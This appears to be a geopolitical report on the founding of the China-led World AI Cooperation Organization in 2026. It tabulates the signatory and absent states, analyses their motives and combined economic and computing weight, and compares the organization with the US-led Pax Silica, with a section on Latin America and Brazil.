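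When the mediation organization opened, only a minority of its signatories had ratified the convention. If WAICO's ratification threshold is low, it will probably start the same way, with China, Russia and a few others as its only full members and some thirty "founding members" still waiting for approval from their parliaments or cabinets. Unless the agreement provides otherwise, the states that ratify early would then choose the first head and write the first rules of procedure, and the others would join after the organization's practices had begun to form.

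## Which states signed

China counts 38 founding members, and the names of 37 are public. Twenty-nine states signed in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and eight more signed in Beijing two weeks later. *Более 25 стран договорились о создании организации по сотрудничеству в сфере ИИ* (2026), in the Russian government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, lists all of the first 29. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists the later eight, with the name and office of each person who signed. A dash in the table means the main reports of the ceremony do not name the signatory.

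| State | Region | Signed in 2026 | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambodia | Asia | 16 July | – |
| China | Asia | 16 July | Wang Yi, foreign minister |
| Indonesia | Asia | 16 July | Airlangga Hartarto, coordinating minister for economic affairs |
| Kazakhstan | Asia | 16 July | Zhaslan Madiyev, deputy prime minister and minister of AI and digital development |
| Kyrgyzstan | Asia | 16 July | – |
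| Laos | Asia | 16 July | Thongsavanh Phomvihane, deputy prime minister and foreign minister |
| Malaysia | Asia | 16 July | – |
| Myanmar | Asia | 16 July | – |
| Oman | Asia | 16 July | – |
| Pakistan | Asia | 16 July | Mohammad Ishaq Dar, deputy prime minister and foreign minister |
| Tajikistan | Asia | 16 July | – |
| Uzbekistan | Asia | 16 July | – |
| Brunei | Asia | 31 July | Pengiran Dato Shamhary, minister of transport and infocommunications |
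| Iran | Asia | 31 July | Abdolreza Rahmani Fazli, ambassador to China |
| Vietnam | Asia | 31 July | Hoang Van Tuan, chargé d'affaires in Beijing |
| Algeria | Africa | 16 July | – |
| Cameroon | Africa | 16 July | – |
| Congo (probably the Republic of the Congo) | Africa | 16 July | – |
| Ethiopia | Africa | 16 July | Belete Molla, minister of innovation and technology |
| Kenya | Africa | 16 July | – |
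| Lesotho | Africa | 16 July | – |
| Mozambique | Africa | 16 July | – |
| Senegal | Africa | 16 July | – |
| South Africa | Africa | 16 July | – |
| Zambia | Africa | 16 July | – |
| Sudan | Africa | 31 July | Omer Mohamed Ahmed Siddig, ambassador to China |
| Tanzania | Africa | 31 July | Khamis Omar Suleiman, ambassador to China |
| Togo | Africa | 31 July | Cina Lawson, minister of digital transformation |
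| Belarus | Europe | 16 July | – |
| Russia | Europe | 16 July | Maksut Shadayev, digital minister, or Maxim Oreshkin, presidential deputy chief of staff |
| Serbia | Europe | 16 July | – |
| Georgia | Caucasus | 31 July | Paata Kalandadze, ambassador to China |
| Brazil | Latin America | 16 July | – |
| Cuba | Caribbean | 16 July | – |
| Nicaragua | Latin America | 16 July | – |
| Venezuela | Latin America | 16 July | – |
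| Dominica | Caribbean | 30 July | Martin Charles, ambassador to China |
| 38th state | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Russia has two names listed because China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and the Russian press disagree about who signed. Shadayev is more likely, since the Russian government had ordered his ministry to sign. Rossiyskaya Gazeta also names him, as does Sputnik's *Russia, China, 25 More States Sign Agreement to Create World AI Cooperation* (2026), which relied on Sputnik's own correspondent. Oreshkin may have led the delegation.

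### Checking the first 29

An early AsiaOne report named Belarus, Brazil, Cuba, Russia, Serbia and Venezuela, plus 10 African and 12 Asian states, which makes 28 of the 29 signatories. Rossiyskaya Gazeta lists 11 Asian states besides China, so AsiaOne's 12 must include China, and the state missing from its list is Nicaragua. *China, Russia, Brazil, 26 other countries to establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (Paulinus, 2026) gives the same regional totals and names China among the 29.

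Sputnik's headline gives a different total, 27. The article refers to Russia, China and "more than 25 other countries", so the headline writer probably dropped the "more than".

Rossiyskaya Gazeta's list matches both regional totals exactly, which is a good reason to trust it. RCC separately lists six former Soviet signatories: Belarus, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) includes Cameroon and Ethiopia. Algeria, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Nicaragua, Oman, Senegal and South Africa have less support because they appear in none of these shorter lists.

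Mozambique is the oddest of these cases. It belongs to Forum Macao, a body through which China works with Portuguese-speaking countries. Yet Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026) mentions only Brazil and China in its headline and opening sentence. Still, AsiaOne and Paulinus both counted ten African signatories, and without Mozambique there would be nine.

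Rossiyskaya Gazeta lists only "Congo", which could be the Republic of the Congo (Brazzaville) or the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The Republic of the Congo is more likely, because Russian newspapers usually add "DR" when they mean the other country, and the Brazzaville government currently co-chairs China's main forum with African states. The Democratic Republic's signature would have been much more surprising, because in December 2025 it signed a partnership with the United States that covers its minerals, including the cobalt and copper that electronics makers need.

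The other is Dominica, a Caribbean island of about 70,000 people. Fudan University's English text refers to the "Dominican Ambassador", which could also mean the ambassador of the Dominican Republic, a country of more than 11 million. The Chinese report from CCTV News names the country as 多米尼克 (Dominica), not 多米尼加 (the Dominican Republic).

### From 29 to 38

Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin received five of the late signatories together on 31 July and watched them sign. Brunei and Togo sent ministers to Beijing. Ambassadors signed for Iran and Sudan, and Vietnam's chargé d'affaires, the diplomat who runs an embassy in the ambassador's absence, signed for Vietnam. Georgia and Tanzania signed separately the same day, and Dominica had signed the day before.

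A junior diplomat's signature has the same legal force as a minister's. Under Article 7 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can sign without proof of authority. Almost everyone else, including a digital minister, normally needs a document from their government called "full powers". Vietnam's chargé would normally have needed this document to sign, so somebody senior in Hanoi had presumably approved the text by the end of July.

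It is less clear why these eight states missed the ceremony. Some may have been waiting for approval at home, and others may have wanted to see who else turned up. The addition of Brunei and Vietnam raised the number of signatories from four to six among APEC's 21 economies, and from five to seven among the 11 members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN).

That leaves one state unidentified. Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's National Development and Reform Commission, gave the figure of 38 at a press conference on 3 November, according to Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news site. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun repeated it six days later, as 曹 and 孙 reported. Neither official is reported to have listed the states. The unidentified state probably signed through its embassy between August and early November, although it could have signed in July without being reported.

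China could only reach 38 founding members by including states that signed after the ceremony, so founding status was not limited to those that signed on the day. Guo said that China welcomed more countries but did not say on what terms, so it is unclear whether a state signing in December 2026 would still count as a founder.

The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank kept its articles open for signature until 31 December 2015, six months after the main ceremony, and the 57 states that signed by then could become founding members. Each founder that joined received 600 extra votes, a modest bonus that mattered most to small shareholders. WAICO's agreement could set a similar deadline, or it could treat every state that signs before it enters into force as a founder. Until China publishes the terms, it will be unclear whether founders gain anything beyond prestige.

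### What the membership looks like

Of the 37 known signatories, 15 are in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. The other, Georgia, lies between Europe and Asia. The signatories have about 3.3 billion people in total, roughly two fifths of the world's population, and more than 40% of them live in China. If each member gets one vote, Dominica will have the same voting power as Indonesia.

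Of the ten full members that the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation had at the start of 2026, all but India signed the WAICO agreement. China and Russia lead that organisation, which is a security and economic group. Most WAICO signatories are not full members of it, so WAICO is not an extension of the older group. But the overlap meant that China could start with governments whose officials its diplomats already met several times a year, which would help to explain how quickly it gathered the first signatures.

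Sanctions and export controls cut Russia, Belarus, Iran and Cuba off from most American AI chips and services, so these signatories risk little in their relations with the United States by joining a Chinese-led body. Sudan signed in the fourth year of a civil war, when its government is very unlikely to have been planning a national AI program. The government probably valued being treated as Sudan's legitimate representative for its own sake.

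But states like these are a minority. Most signatories can still buy American technology, and several have sought closer ties with American companies or European institutions in recent years. Their reasons for signing are better evidence of the organization's appeal.

### Russia, Kazakhstan and Ethiopia in their own words

Russia gave the plainest explanation for joining, in remarks to a Russian audience. Rossiyskaya Gazeta quoted Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko as saying that active participation would help promote Russian technology and expertise in foreign markets. He added that Russia was one of the few countries with its own large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

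Russia may struggle to attract foreign users for its AI models, because Chinese companies give away open-weight models that are generally stronger. A ministry in Zambia or Laos that wanted an alternative to American AI would have little reason to choose a Russian model unless Russia offered better terms, or support in a language that the Chinese companies had neglected. Central Asia looks like Russia's best chance, because many officials there work in Russian.

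Grigorenko also said that Russia had long argued for transparent rules for "extraterritorial" technologies, presumably meaning foreign platforms that operate in one country under the laws and sanctions of another. On the same day, Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported that Max, a state-backed Russian messaging app, had disappeared from Google's app store, and that the removal of its parent company's services had drawn accusations in the Russian parliament of sanctions pressure.

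Kazakhstan talked more about standing. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev praised China's leadership in setting up the organization and said it could become a leading institution in shaping AI's future. Tokayev was bound to be polite as a guest at China's conference, and Xinhua, a Chinese state agency, chose which of his remarks to report. His government's offers to host the inaugural meeting and a regional office are better evidence of what Kazakhstan wants, because hosting would cost money and either role would make the country the organization's most visible member after China.

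This suits how Kazakhstan has been presenting itself. It created a ministry for AI in September 2025, and the minister, Madiyev, signed the agreement. It has also kept buying American chips. Its national supercomputer, which opened in July 2025, runs on Nvidia chips, and in November 2025, during a visit by Tokayev to Washington, Kazakhstan announced a deal worth about $2 billion for more. Those chips need US export licenses, so Kazakhstan's AI plans depend heavily on American goodwill. Tokayev evidently judged that a leading role in WAICO would not endanger that goodwill.

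Ethiopia's statement was the most general. Its Ministry of Innovation and Technology said that membership reflected a "growing commitment to artificial intelligence, digital transformation and international technology cooperation", according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). The ministry then repeated the organization's official purpose almost word for word. The reported statement does not mention a project, a sum of money or a number of training places that Ethiopia expected to receive.

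Ethiopia may have had private promises that it did not want to publicize, or it may have signed mainly to be present at the start, in case something useful came of it. The second explanation is easier to believe, because signing required almost nothing of Ethiopia, and a state that stays out of a new organization has no say over its first budget and programs.

In these remarks, none of the three governments described joining as choosing China over the United States. They also didn't mention losing control of advanced AI, although Xi raised it in his speech the morning after the signing.

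### Pakistan and Indonesia

Each government's choice of signatory offers a small clue to how it saw the agreement, though governments often send whoever is free to travel. Pakistan and Laos sent their foreign ministers, as China did. Indonesia sent the minister who coordinates economic policy, and Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Togo and Brunei sent ministers responsible for technology or communications.

Pakistan had both diplomatic and practical reasons to join. China is its main arms supplier and a major creditor, and refusing a project that Xi had backed personally would have been awkward. Pakistan could also use the courses and computing power that the organization is supposed to provide. Its national AI policy, which the cabinet approved in July 2025, aims to train a million people in AI by 2030. That would be difficult for a government that has repeatedly needed loans from the International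 Monetary Fund, so it would welcome help from almost any source.

Pakistan also has ties to both China and the United States. It improved its relations with the Trump administration in 2025 and agreed to supply minerals to an American company. If the United States offered comparable training, Pakistan would probably accept it as well as China's.

Indonesia has more options and uses most of them. It joined BRICS, the group of large emerging economies that includes China and Russia, in January 2025, while applying to join the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Microsoft announced a $1.7 billion investment in Indonesian cloud computing and AI in 2024. Airlangga, who signed the WAICO agreement, had led Indonesia's tariff negotiations with the United States the year before, so the government knew what Washington might object to. Indonesian officials call their foreign policy "free and active",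 which in practice has meant joining rival groups and resisting pressure to choose between them.

### Signatories with ties to the United States and the EU

Serbia has the closest institutional ties to Europe of any signatory. It has been a candidate for EU membership since 2012 and takes part in the EU's joint supercomputing program, which in 2025 chose it as one of 13 places to host a branch of the EU's network of AI computing centers. Like Brazil and Senegal, Serbia also belongs to the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, which the OECD hosts and whose members commit to human rights and democratic values. Serbia hosted the partnership's annual summit in Belgrade in December 2024.

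Serbia's ties to China are just as deliberate. A free trade agreement between the two countries took effect in July 2024, and Chinese companies own Serbia's largest steelworks and copper mine. Signing in Shanghai fits Serbia's long habit of seeking partners while its EU accession drags on. This is an inference from Serbia's consistent conduct, which is weaker evidence than a frank statement of its motives.

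Vietnam has worked more closely with American companies. Its government signed an agreement with Nvidia in December 2024 to set up an AI research center and a data center. Its AI law, passed a year later, sorts systems by risk, much as the EU's does. Vietnam also has a territorial dispute with China in the South China Sea and is wary of depending on its larger neighbor. Signing two weeks late, through a chargé d'affaires, may have been a way to join without much ceremony, but the ambassador may equally have been away.

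Georgia signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on the day it opened in September 2024. Its government has since shelved talks on joining the EU and moved closer to China, but it has not withdrawn its signature. The convention and the Shanghai agreement are compatible in principle, so Georgia could accept duties to protect human rights under the first and attend training courses under the second.

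Kenya is another example. It was a founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which the United States launched in November 2024 to coordinate government testing of AI models. The network's other members include the EU, Britain and Japan. Kenyan officials therefore have experience with testing, which no public account of WAICO includes among its functions. If a member proposed that WAICO test models for dangerous capabilities, it could plausibly be Kenya.

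Because of these overlaps, a signature is poor evidence that a state has sided with China. So far no signatory is known to have given up an American or European project to join, which is consistent with China's assurance about cooperation with third parties. Taking part in both would become harder if WAICO's technical standards came to differ from those of other groups. Serbia would probably be affected first, because a state that joins the EU must apply the EU's AI law and end or renegotiate any treaty that conflicts with EU law. Serbia would have to end its trade agreement with China when it joined, but it could remain in WAICO as long as the organization's standards stayed voluntary.

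## Which states did not sign, and why

None of the 37 founding members whose names are public belongs to the OECD. The absent states therefore include the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Turkey and Mexico. All 27 EU members are missing too, as are India, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

The unnamed 38th founding member is unlikely to be one of these states. A signature from Japan or India would have made news. WAICO already had 38 members about a month after the ceremony, and Singapore was still deciding in September, according to The Next Web's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*.

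| Government | Kind of absence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Opposed to such bodies in principle | Officials' statements since July 2025, none known to name WAICO |
| Singapore | Invited and undecided | The government's answer in parliament, 9 September 2026 |
| India | Sent officials to the conference, did not sign | Indian press reports |
| Thailand | Prime minister spoke at the conference, did not sign | The published lists of signatories |
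| Germany, South Korea | Took part in early talks, did not sign | A Chinese vice foreign minister's account from 2025 |
| Taiwan | Almost certainly never invited | Beijing regards the island as a Chinese province |
| Britain, Canada, Japan, Australia, Turkey, Mexico, Saudi Arabia, UAE, other EU members | Unclear | Absence from the published lists |

### The United States

No American official appears to have commented on WAICO by name on the record, but the Trump administration objected to bodies of this kind well before the signing. In its AI Action Plan, published three days before Li Qiang proposed the organization in July 2025, the administration supported cooperation among "likeminded nations". It also complained that too many international efforts had pushed burdensome regulation or come under the influence of Chinese companies, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards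 but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026). In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, said the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". He was more open to coordinating with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to infrastructure and deepfakes.

At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the United States said it "totally rejects" global governance of AI, according to Intelligibberish's *75 Nations Sign the Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026). But it also endorsed the summit's declaration. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* described this as a possible sign that Washington would accept voluntary commitments, though not binding rules or new institutions. Public accounts suggest that WAICO's work would also be mostly voluntary, so fear of binding rules only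 partly explains why the United States did not sign. It would probably object to an organization hosted by China, however weak its powers were.

The closest thing to an official response is a letter that the State Department drafted over the summer. Reuters reported on it in *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*, which The Jerusalem Post carried on 16 August. The letter was meant for the 35 countries that had signed an American "AI Opportunity Statement" in June, including the members of Pax Silica. The department wrote that joining Pax Silica was a commitment that "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives". The draft does not mention China or WAICO, but Kazakhstan had just alarmed officials in Washington by becoming the only country known to have joined both WAICO and Pax Silica.

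The State Department would not comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents". China's embassy said such actions "will only stifle global AI advances". The department had still not sent the letter when The Next Web reported soon afterwards that WAICO had grown to 38 members.

The letter cannot explain why states did not sign in July, because news of it came a month later. It may have had some effect since then. WAICO had 38 founding members in August, and China still gave the same number on 9 November, 曹 and 孙 reported. But the keenest governments had already signed by August, so membership growth would probably have slowed anyway.

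The US government has also dealt directly with China, though not very consistently. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries set up an alert system for AI incidents (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). AI governance was also expected to come up during Xi's visit to Washington that week (PBS News, *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation*, 2026). But Trump then called for leaving AI "exactly where it is", a position that Gold contrasted with Xi's in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (2026). By 2 October, Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

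The Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) identifies the beginnings of an American answer to WAICO in a statement on emerging technologies that innovation ministers from the G20 group of large economies agreed on 2 September. China's representatives also agreed to it, so it hardly gives other countries a rival group to join. The same article states that China "left out" the United States. That may be true, but China had said in June that all parties were welcome, and neither government is known to have said whether the United States was invited.

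### Singapore and India

Singapore has given the clearest official answer of any state that did not sign. On 9 September its digital minister told parliament that China had invited the country to take part in WAICO, and that the government would consider the invitation alongside its wider dealings with China and other AI initiatives. The text published by the minister's department (MDDI, 2026) adds that ASEAN has no common position on WAICO or Pax Silica. The minister also thought it "less meaningful" to compare initiatives one by one.

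Singapore was one of the seven founders of Pax Silica, so accepting would test the American warning. It also has little reason to hurry. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) describes the founding agreement in more detail than the official summaries do. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, the organization claims that any state can join, and its decision-making Council can admit non-members as observers. Singapore could therefore send officials to meetings without becoming a member, if the Council agreed. (SESEC's sources include a Digital Watch page with the agreement's title, so the text may be public after all.)

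In August 2025, Outlook Business' *India Signals Cautious Backing for China's Global AI Body* reported that Prime Minister Narendra Modi, who was about to visit China, would support dialogue on AI governance but would not take India into WAICO. India sent a delegation to the 2026 conference at the level of joint secretary, a senior civil service rank, and was the only founding member of BRICS not to join the organization, according to India's World's *China's WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order*.

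The magazine attributes the decision to worries about Chinese influence over critical technologies and to the state of relations between the two countries, whose soldiers fought a deadly border clash in 2020. India had other reasons too. It joined Pax Silica in February 2026, the month it hosted its own AI summit, and, as Intelligibberish notes, it wants to speak for the Global South itself. Joining a Shanghai organization with the same ambition would have made that harder. These explanations come from outsiders, and the Indian government may have weighed the matter differently.

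Some Indian commentators think staying out was a mistake. *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an opinion article in The Week, calls it a "self-imposed absence" from the alliances forming around AI. But staying out seems to do India little immediate harm, because its startups didn't need a treaty to use Chinese open-weight models. India's World reports that they already use these models to save money, and that some switch to them after starting on leading American ones. The government also spent only 3.79 billion of the 20 billion rupees it had set aside for AI in the year to March 2026, which suggests that its own program has bigger problems than a shortage of foreign partners.

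### Europe, the Gulf and the other absentees

The remaining absences are harder to interpret, because each government may have refused, hesitated or never been invited. In July 2025 Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu said that more than thirty countries had taken part in discussions about the proposal, including Russia, Germany, South Korea and South Africa, according to Wizcazea's *China offers Global South role in AI governance push*. A year later Russia and South Africa signed, but Germany and South Korea did not. Taking part in discussions at that stage didn't commit a country to joining, so this doesn't show that either Germany or South Korea changed its mind.

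Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia helped the United States found Pax Silica, which probably explains why they did not sign. The EU has its own AI law and money for computing. It has little use for WAICO's training courses, and would presumably be reluctant to help a Chinese-hosted body write technical standards that might compete with European ones. India's World says nobody expects a Western country to join.

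In the Gulf, Oman signed and its larger neighbors did not. The UAE and Qatar had joined Pax Silica in January 2026, and both the UAE and Saudi Arabia are building very large data centers around American chips, which need US export licenses. The United States relaxed its chip curbs for the UAE around the time of the signing, in return for support in the Iran conflict, according to a headline that ran beside MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. That would have made it an odd time to sign an agreement with China. Dependence on American chips is not a full explanation, because Kazakhstan also depends on them and signed, but the Gulf states have far more at stake.

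Turkey fits none of these patterns well. It belongs to NATO but asked to join BRICS in 2024, and joining WAICO would have suited its habit of working with both sides. Mexico's absence makes more sense, given that its Latin American neighbors also did not sign.

### The members' combined weight

The 37 named members have about 40% of the world's people, according to UN estimates for 2025, and about the same share of its land. SESEC reports a higher Chinese estimate of "nearly half" for both.

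Their economic share is smaller. The International Monetary Fund's estimates for 2025 put China's output at about $19.4 trillion and the other 36 members' at roughly $10.3 trillion, out of a world total of about $117 trillion. The US economy, at around $30.6 trillion, is slightly larger than all of theirs together. (Adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries would raise the members' share from a quarter to about a third.)

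Computing power is the hardest to measure, because companies keep much of it secret. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15%. All other countries, including Japan, the EU members and the Gulf states, shared the remaining 10%, so WAICO's members other than China had at most part of that.

| Share of world total | All 37 named members | Without China |
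|---|---|---|
| Population, 2025 | 40% | 23% |
| GDP at market exchange rates, 2025 | 25% | 9% |
| AI supercomputer performance, early 2025 | 15–25%, probably near the bottom | Under 10%, probably a few percent |

The computing figures are rough and already old, because Epoch AI's data covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world's total and companies have built a great deal since. Epoch AI also counted machines by location, which overstates how much computing power a country like Malaysia controls, since foreign companies own many of the chips there. These limits are unlikely to change the conclusion that China supplies most of the members' economic weight and nearly all of their computing power.

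By the same figures, the members' share of world population would rise from 40% to about 58% if India joined, but their share of GDP would rise by only three or four percentage points. If the United States joined, their share of computing power would rise from about 15% to at least 90%.

### Governing AI without the frontier laboratories

That last figure is the main reason to doubt that WAICO can govern AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which make the strongest publicly available models, are American companies. Nvidia, also American, designs most of the leading AI chips, and a Taiwanese company manufactures them with machines from the Netherlands. If WAICO's members agreed to require every laboratory to test its models for dangerous capabilities before release, none of these companies would have to comply, because their home governments are not members.

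The US government, by contrast, can act on them directly. India's World reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department briefly stopped foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, then lifted the restriction after additional safeguards were introduced.

WAICO's members could try to impose rules on American companies that sell in their markets, as the EU does with its AI law. Each member would have to pass the rules into national law, and the threat of losing access to these markets would be weak. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, so they would lose nothing there. The other 36 members account for about 9% of world GDP, roughly half the EU's share, and the American companies already stay out of Russia, Iran and several other member states.

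The counterargument is that China is a member, and its companies publish the strongest open-weight models. Alibaba's Qwen models passed three billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's across 2026, according to figures from the model-sharing site Hugging Face reported by The Next Web. India's World reports that use of Chinese models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among models, reached 25 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models process) in the last week of June, 78% more than use of American models.

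Both figures overstate China's lead. One developer's software can download the same model thousands of times. OpenRouter attracts people who compare prices, while most users of ChatGPT or Claude go directly to the company that makes it. But the figures show that Chinese models have spread widely, including in countries that did not sign. A safety test that Chinese laboratories had to pass before publishing a model would therefore also protect people in India and the United States.

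China, however, could impose such a test under its own law, without WAICO, and it makes the important decisions about its models at home. Reuters reported in August, in an article carried by The Jerusalem Post, that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading models. There is no sign that the other founding members would have a say, although they would be among the first affected.

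WAICO is mostly meant to spread AI, not to control frontier laboratories. Xi spoke in July of preventing "new historical injustices" in AI, DW reported. In November the foreign ministry said the organization would concentrate on practical cooperation with the Global South and capacity building, according to 曹 and 孙. An Asian diplomat told Reuters that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries", as quoted in The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. Most of the absences matter much less for this aim. For example, a course teaching Zambian engineers to adapt an open-weight model would need neither OpenAI's help nor Washington's permission to download the model.

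*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, describes a Chinese AI industry that is adapting to a shortage of computing power but is still affected by it. China may therefore not have many advanced chips to spare for other members.

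## Latin America between Pax Silica and the Shanghai organization

The United States and China both recruited in Latin America in 2026, so the region is a good test of the claim that WAICO and Pax Silica are splitting the world into two AI camps. By early December, five Latin American and Caribbean states had signed the Shanghai agreement and five others had joined Pax Silica. None is known to have done both, and the region's other 23 states had apparently done neither.

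### What Pax Silica is

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in Washington on 12 December 2025. The name joins the Latin word for peace to silica, the compound that manufacturers refine into silicon for chips (The Korea Times, 2025). Seven states signed its declaration that day: the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025) is a short political statement that has no ratification clause and does not set up a secretariat, a budget or a voting rule.

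Most of its promises are loose. The signatories "encourage efforts to partner" on the layers of industry that AI depends on, including semiconductors, computing power, minerals refining, energy and frontier models. They "seek to build and deploy" trusted information networks, including fiber-optic cables and data centers, and will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. They do not commit to a number of chips, a price for lithium or a date.

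The passages on security are a little firmer. The signatories intend to cooperate on investment security, which usually means checking who is buying sensitive companies, and to act against unfair trade practices "as appropriate". They want to reduce "excessive dependencies" and think it important to cooperate in enforcing their own rules on sensitive technology. The text never mentions China, but China refines most of the world's lithium and rare earths, and the declaration's complaints about overcapacity and dumping are ones Washington usually makes about Chinese factories.

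The breadth of the Pax Silica declaration matters to Latin America because the region makes few chips but has copper, lithium and electricity. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that some Indian commentators took Pax Silica for a semiconductor club, although the State Department had always presented it as more about AI than chips.

Pax Silica had 24 members by its second summit, in June 2026. Startmag, an Italian news site, lists India, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, the Philippines, Norway and several EU states among those that joined after the launch. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. Published totals differ slightly, partly because only some include the EU as a member. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by a Washington think tank, gives 25 signatories by August.

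At the same summit, 35 governments signed a separate text, the AI Opportunity statement, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has published as the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. It covers governance as well as supply chains. Its signatories support "pro-innovation" regulation and private investment in data centers, and plan to explore exporting their AI technology jointly to partner countries. Startmag reports that Helberg, who runs Pax Silica for the State Department, promotes "innovation sovereignty" as an alternative to the "digital sovereignty" favored in UN texts, and thinks digital sovereignty could lead to "synchronized mediocrity".

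In November the United States and nine partners signed a further declaration, named after San Francisco. It creates five working groups on protecting technology and infrastructure but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) reports that a proposed $250 million fund has raised questions about who will pay and who will monitor the spending. The ten signatories make up well under half of Pax Silica's members, so a smaller group willing to go further may be forming within it.

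### The region's two lists

| State | Shanghai agreement | Pax Silica | Population in 2025, millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Signed 16 July 2026 | No | 213 |
| Venezuela | Signed 16 July 2026 | No | 28 |
| Cuba | Signed 16 July 2026 | No | 11 |
| Nicaragua | Signed 16 July 2026 | No | 7 |
| Dominica | Signed 30 July 2026 | No | 0.07 |
| Argentina | No | Joined June 2026 | 46 |
| Chile | No | Joined 26 June 2026 | 20 |
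| Costa Rica | No | Joined 26 June 2026 | 5 |
| Panama | No | Joined June 2026 | 5 |
| Paraguay | No | Joined 23 October 2026 | 7 |
| Mexico | No | No | 132 |
| 22 other states | No | No | About 195 |

Nicaragua is the least certain entry, because ZOL FM and other early reports mention only Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela from the region. China's unnamed 38th founding member could also be Latin American.

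The Shanghai signatories have about 39% of the region's people and the Pax Silica members about 12%. Roughly half live in states that have joined neither, which fits poorly with the idea of a region split in two.

Domestic politics explains much of the region's split between the two groups. Cuba, Venezuela, Nicaragua and Dominica all belong to ALBA, a left-wing alliance that Cuba and Venezuela founded in 2004, so their signatures are weak evidence of any new Chinese appeal. All five states that joined Pax Silica had right or center-right governments at the time. A change of government might therefore reverse some of these choices. Brazil, which has about four fifths of the population of the region's Shanghai signatories, fits neither pattern.

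### Brazil

Brazil sent Esther Dweck, its minister for management and innovation in public services, to Shanghai. A photograph caption in Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) places her among the founding members' representatives at the ceremony, so she probably signed. Her ministry runs the federal government's digital services, which suggests Brazil saw the agreement at least partly as a way to improve them.

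The government's stated reasons are practical. TeleSíntese's *Brasil participa da fundação de organização internacional WAICO* (2026) reports that the government expects WAICO to match what some members can supply with what others need, support training, help coordinate national strategies and encourage joint research, including open-source projects. The article also lists cooperation on AI's risks among the organization's aims, which Xinhua's account of its functions did not. It adds that WAICO has its own legal personality, so the organization could own property and sign contracts in its own name.

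Farinelli (2026), in *Brasil adere iniciativa da China para regulação da Inteligência Artificial*, quotes the Brazilian foreign ministry's note as supporting AI that is beneficial, safe, ethical, trustworthy and human-centered. "Ethical" and "trustworthy" appeared in Russian descriptions of the agreement but not in the Chinese summaries. Now that a second government has used both words, they are quite likely to be in the treaty's text.

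Brazil has signed the agreement, but its government said that membership would follow the country's internal procedures, including eventual ratification, and gave no timetable. The president has to send the treaty to Congress, where the Chamber of Deputies votes first and then the Senate. If both approve, the president may ratify it, but doesn't have to. A new presidential term begins in January 2027, and the Congress elected in October 2026 takes its seats in February, so the people who complete the process may not be those who started it.

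Brazil's AI cooperation with China began before WAICO. The two governments signed a memorandum in May 2025 on areas including infrastructure, training and the exchange of experience with applications, according to Brasil de Fato's *China-Brazil AI agreement reinforces joint researches and infrastructure development* (2025). Forum Macao's *Brazil and China Strengthen AI Co-operation to Support State Capacity* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Brazil's science ministry and Serpro, the federal data-processing company, agreed with the Chinese company iFlytek to develop AI for the state and transfer knowledge to Brazil. The United States has restricted exports to iFlytek since 2019. Wang Yi offered Brazil more cooperation in September, according to China Daily's *China ready to boost AI cooperation with Brazil* (2026).

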